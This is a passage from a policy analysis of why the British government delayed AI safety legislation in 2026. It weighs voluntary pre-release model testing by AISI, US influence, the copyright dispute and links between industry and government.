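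Narayan argued for relying on cooperation because Britain gets models before release without a law, while no country outside the United States gets them because of one. Mythos 5.1 weakened that case two months later, when Britain was denied early access even though it had no AI safety law. It was the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch, although Anthropic gave it to comparable American organizations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

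Reynolds could answer that a law would make such refusals more common. Liam Byrne, the committee's chairman, thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That depends on whether a developer would rather leave the British market than submit a model for testing. For a company with many British customers, a few weeks of tests would probably cost less than leaving. But AISI's early access is voluntary, and a developer can withdraw it with almost no consequences.

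AISI's work is good evidence against the idea that the companies simply captured the government. It kept testing models throughout the delay and published results unfavourable to their developers. In December it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest hacking test. But its success also meant that ministers had something to lose by legislating, and Reynolds cited a similar fear when he rejected a law.

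This political leverage is structural power of the kind Lindblom described, since there is no public sign that any company threatened to withhold models if Britain legislated. It comes from the models, not from electricity.

### Other reasons for the delay

The American government may have mattered more than any company. Byrne said in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models, and British officials saw Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as falling into line with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears that Washington alone would review frontier models. British ministers may therefore have worried about Washington's reaction to a law even if the companies could accept one. OpenAI asked for binding national rules in September, though for the United States, according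 to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

The copyright dispute probably made a general AI bill less attractive to the government. Ministers had said that both frontier AI and copyright might need new laws, and a bill on one would have invited amendments on the other. The dispute is a weaker explanation for the lack of a short bill on testing.

Lack of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation for the delay, because the government found time for cybersecurity legislation and planned another bill to make regulators promote growth. Ministers expect that bill to help companies try out AI under relaxed rules.

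The change of prime minister seems to have made little difference. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in the summer of 2026, and the Financial Times reported that Burnham's team was uneasy about relying on American technology. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a global code on AI, but his business secretary rejected a national AI law. This suggests that dependence on American models constrained both governments.

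Anthropic has also hired people with government connections. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, became a senior adviser. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* reported no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chairman of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers how they would manage the conflict of interest. These appointments may help Anthropic get a hearing in government, but nothing published links them to the bill's delay.

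### Which channels appear in Britain

OpenAI's pause comes closest to an exchange of investment for policy, because the company publicly stated its conditions for investing. Those conditions did not include safety rules, and the government did not visibly give way on copyright.

The overlap between work on AI investment and work on safety law is clearer inside the government than inside the companies. Narayan handled growth zones, negotiated for AI processors and spoke for the government on safety legislation. Holding all three jobs gave him a reason to avoid upsetting the companies he was courting, although he cited access to models, rather than investment, as his reason for avoiding a law.

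The companies were only weakly committed to their investments, since OpenAI could pause and Microsoft could leave. The government did not put energy and safety in one bill, and Parliament gave safety too much attention for electricity to have crowded it out. Ministers also did not make growth zones or grid connections conditional on model testing. They had little electricity to offer, and Narayan had already described the shortage as a form of protection.
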